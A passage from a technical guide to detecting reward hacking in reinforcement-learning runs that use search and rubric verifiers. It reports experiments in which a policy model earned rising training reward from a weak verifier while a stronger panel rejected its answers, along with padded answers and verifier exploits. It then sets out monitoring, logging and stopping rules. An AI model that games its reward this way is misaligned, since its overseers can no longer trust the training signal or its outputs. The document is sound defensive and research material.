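| Language model judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Full *Gaia2* verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that the judge alone accepted about a third of the failed attempts, which gives it a J of about 0.50. The full verifier's J is about 0.95.

The same method works for search rewards. The tester starts with a correct, well-supported answer. Rewording it should leave the reward unchanged. Altering a date or removing a required fact should lower the reward, and adding true but irrelevant sentences should not raise it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) can guide the choice of alterations. It classifies 53,447 cases in which a verifier wrongly decided that an answer met a requirement. In 32.9 per cent of them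 the answer lacked one of several required parts, and in 21.1 per cent it matched only the broad topic.

### Training with a weak and a strong verifier

Those cases came from an experiment, published in May 2026, on how a verifier's quality affects a whole run. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the reward depended on which criteria the verifier marked as met. GPT-4o-mini was the weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, graded the same answers.

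| Measure | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the panel rejected, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 at update 200 | 0.319 at update 350 |
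| HealthBench score at update 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

"New credit" means criteria that the training verifier accepted but had rejected at the previous check, 25 updates earlier. By the end of the weak medical run, all three panel members rejected about two-thirds of this new credit. The score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, had lost a quarter of its gain since peaking at update 200. Meanwhile, the training reward kept rising, so someone watching only that reward would have seen no reason to stop the run.

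The experiment didn't involve search, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. The panel consists of language models, which may miss the same errors as the verifiers. But the panel agreed fairly well with medical and science experts, and policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in rejected credit.

The rubric was inadequate even with a strong verifier. In the medical run that used the strong verifier, the panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, which encourages padding in the same way as a reward for supported claims.

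### Comparing two verifiers during training

A supervisor can use a similar comparison to follow a run. Every 25 updates, the current policy answers the same 300 questions, none of which are used for training. The training verifier and a stronger, unused verifier score the same answers, and the supervisor tracks

gap = average training reward − average score from the unused verifier

The table shows how a run might develop, using invented numbers:

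| Update | Training reward | Unused verifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The initial gap between the scores matters little, because the unused verifier may just be stricter. Up to update 100, nearly all the improvement appears in both scores. Over the next 100 updates, the training reward rises by 0.11 but the other score rises by only 0.04, so the policy is increasingly rewarded for things the better verifier doesn't accept. After update 200, the training reward keeps rising while the other score falls. One low score isn't enough reason to stop, since chance can easily move an average over 300 questions by 0.03. If the next check confirms the fall, the supervisor should stop the run and go back to the model saved around update 200.

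The gap can also grow because the training verifier's search results have changed. Rescoring the fixed set of answers distinguishes the two causes. Those answers never change, so if their training reward also rises, the scoring has changed.

If a stronger judge reads the same false page as the training verifier, both will accept the same false claim and the gap will stay flat. The unused verifier should therefore have its own evidence, and people should check some of its verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found in simulations that reward could keep rising while correctness fell, and that nothing in the training data separated right answers from wrong ones the verifier accepted. Outside audits supplied this information, and auditing a larger share of the exploits made the policy less likely to end up using them.

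If the unused verifier makes 33 searches per answer, as VeriScore did in the tests at Baidu, each check requires 9,900 searches. At 70 cents per thousand, the searches cost about $7, and running the judge adds to that.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that takes less compute and needs no second verifier. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the software compares how likely the policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score. It could support the comparison with a second verifier, but nobody has shown that it works for search rewards.

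### What to log and when to stop

During the training of *DR Tulu*, the team's account with its search provider ran out of credit several times. Tool errors rose, and so did the number of tool calls, because the model retried the failed ones. The reward and the length of the model's outputs fell until the team refilled the account. Tracking failure rates for each service would have made the cause clear, whereas someone watching only the number of searches could have concluded that the model was learning to search more.

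| Quantity to log | What a change may mean | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each service, after retries | an outage, an empty account, or queries that cause errors | pause above 2% |
| Searches per rollout | a rise may be retries or padding; a fall may mean guessing from memory | investigate if the unused verifier's score doesn't improve |
| Share of unresolved claims | missing evidence, or claims that are hard to check | pause if it also rises for the fixed answers |
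| Age of cached results | evidence or answer keys may be out of date | refresh before the next update if facts have expired |
| Groups with identical rewards | all low: an outage or hard questions; all high: easy questions or an exploit | pause if the share suddenly doubles |
| Score of the fixed answers | a change in the judge, search service or software | pause if it leaves the range measured before training |
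| Gap between the two verifiers | reward hacking | stop if the gap grows and the unused verifier's score falls at two checks in a row |

The limits in the last column are starting points. The 2 per cent limit is well below the 10 per cent that clearly damaged training in the fault experiment. It is also close to the rate at which, in the earlier calculation, a 20-call strategy began to earn less reward than a worse 5-call one. An update with 512 rollouts and three searches in each makes 1,536 calls. If 1 per cent of calls normally fail, about 15 failures are expected per update, and 31 would be four standard deviations above that. A supervisor could therefore spot a doubling of the failure rate within one update if failures are independent.

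The log should also count groups the software discards. Liu and colleagues drop any group with fewer than two usable rollouts, so a serious outage could remove groups from the update without increasing the share of groups with identical rewards.

Training should pause for a fault that the trainer can fix, such as an empty account, and resume from a model saved before the fault began. Control queries can help decide whether the service or the policy caused the fault. If the policy is hacking the reward, the run should stop altogether, because continuing with the same reward would bring the problem back. The fixed answers should also be scored before and after any restart to show whether the scoring has changed. The reward in *DR Tulu* jumped sharply after a restart around update 2,000, and this check would have shown whether the scoring was different.

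Verma recommends setting limits before the run, and says most failing runs show warning signs 30 to 100 updates before the reward visibly breaks. The most useful sign was that the model's outputs steadily became less varied. If this pattern holds beyond Verma's small runs, a check every 25 updates should leave time to act.

### How many turns to sample

Logged quantities reveal only the problems that somebody thought to measure. Finding unfamiliar behaviour requires reading what the policy writes. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of turns, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independently sampled turns is

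1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator in about 35 of every 100,000 turns. At that rate, p is 0.00035:

| Turns sampled | Expected number of cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 5,000 | 1.75 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 97% |

The reader also has to recognise the behaviour. If a grading model spots only half the cases, the chance of finding one in 10,000 turns drops from 97 to 83 per cent.

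The chance of finding a case also depends on how the trainer draws the sample. Suppose each rollout has ten turns, and a rollout with the behaviour shows it in five of them. At the same rate of 35 turns per 100,000, only seven rollouts in 10,000 contain the behaviour. Reading 1,000 complete rollouts covers 10,000 turns but gives only about a 50 per cent chance of finding a case. Reading one random turn from each of 10,000 rollouts brings the chance back to 97 per cent, although the grader may need earlier turns for context.

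If a behaviour doesn't appear in a sample of 10,000 turns, its true rate could still be as high as about 30 in 100,000, by the 3/n rule. The behaviour may also appear later, because training keeps changing the policy. A language model can screen a new sample at regular intervals, and people can then read the cases it flags and a random selection of the rest.

### Checklist

"Experiment" means at least one study tested the step or demonstrated the problem the step addresses. Most of these studies did not train a policy with live search.

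| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Score known right and wrong answers, and calculate J for each type of question | Experiment |
| Before | Rescore them the same day, a week later and with a second search service | Experiment for changing results; judgement for the schedule |
| Before | Inject timeouts, refusals and empty results, and confirm that no service failure becomes a score | Judgement |
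| Before | Give the policy plausible but wrong results | Experiment |
| Before | Try empty, padded, code-like and subtly altered answers | Experiment |
| Before | Reserve a stronger verifier for checks only | Experiment |
| Before | Give that verifier its own evidence | Judgement |
| Before | Write down the limits and name who can stop the run | Judgement |
| During | Compare both verifiers on 300 questions every 25 updates | Experiment for the comparison; judgement for the stopping rule |
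| During | Compare some answers with the starting model's, without a rubric | Experiment |
| During | Log every quantity in the monitoring table | Judgement, supported by the *DR Tulu* outages |
| During | Pause if more than 2% of calls to a service fail after retries | Judgement |
| During | Rescore the fixed answers regularly and after every restart | Judgement |
| During | Screen 10,000 turns from different rollouts at regular intervals | Judgement; the sample size comes from the calculation |
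| After a stop | Return to the last model that passed, and fix the reward before continuing | Judgement |
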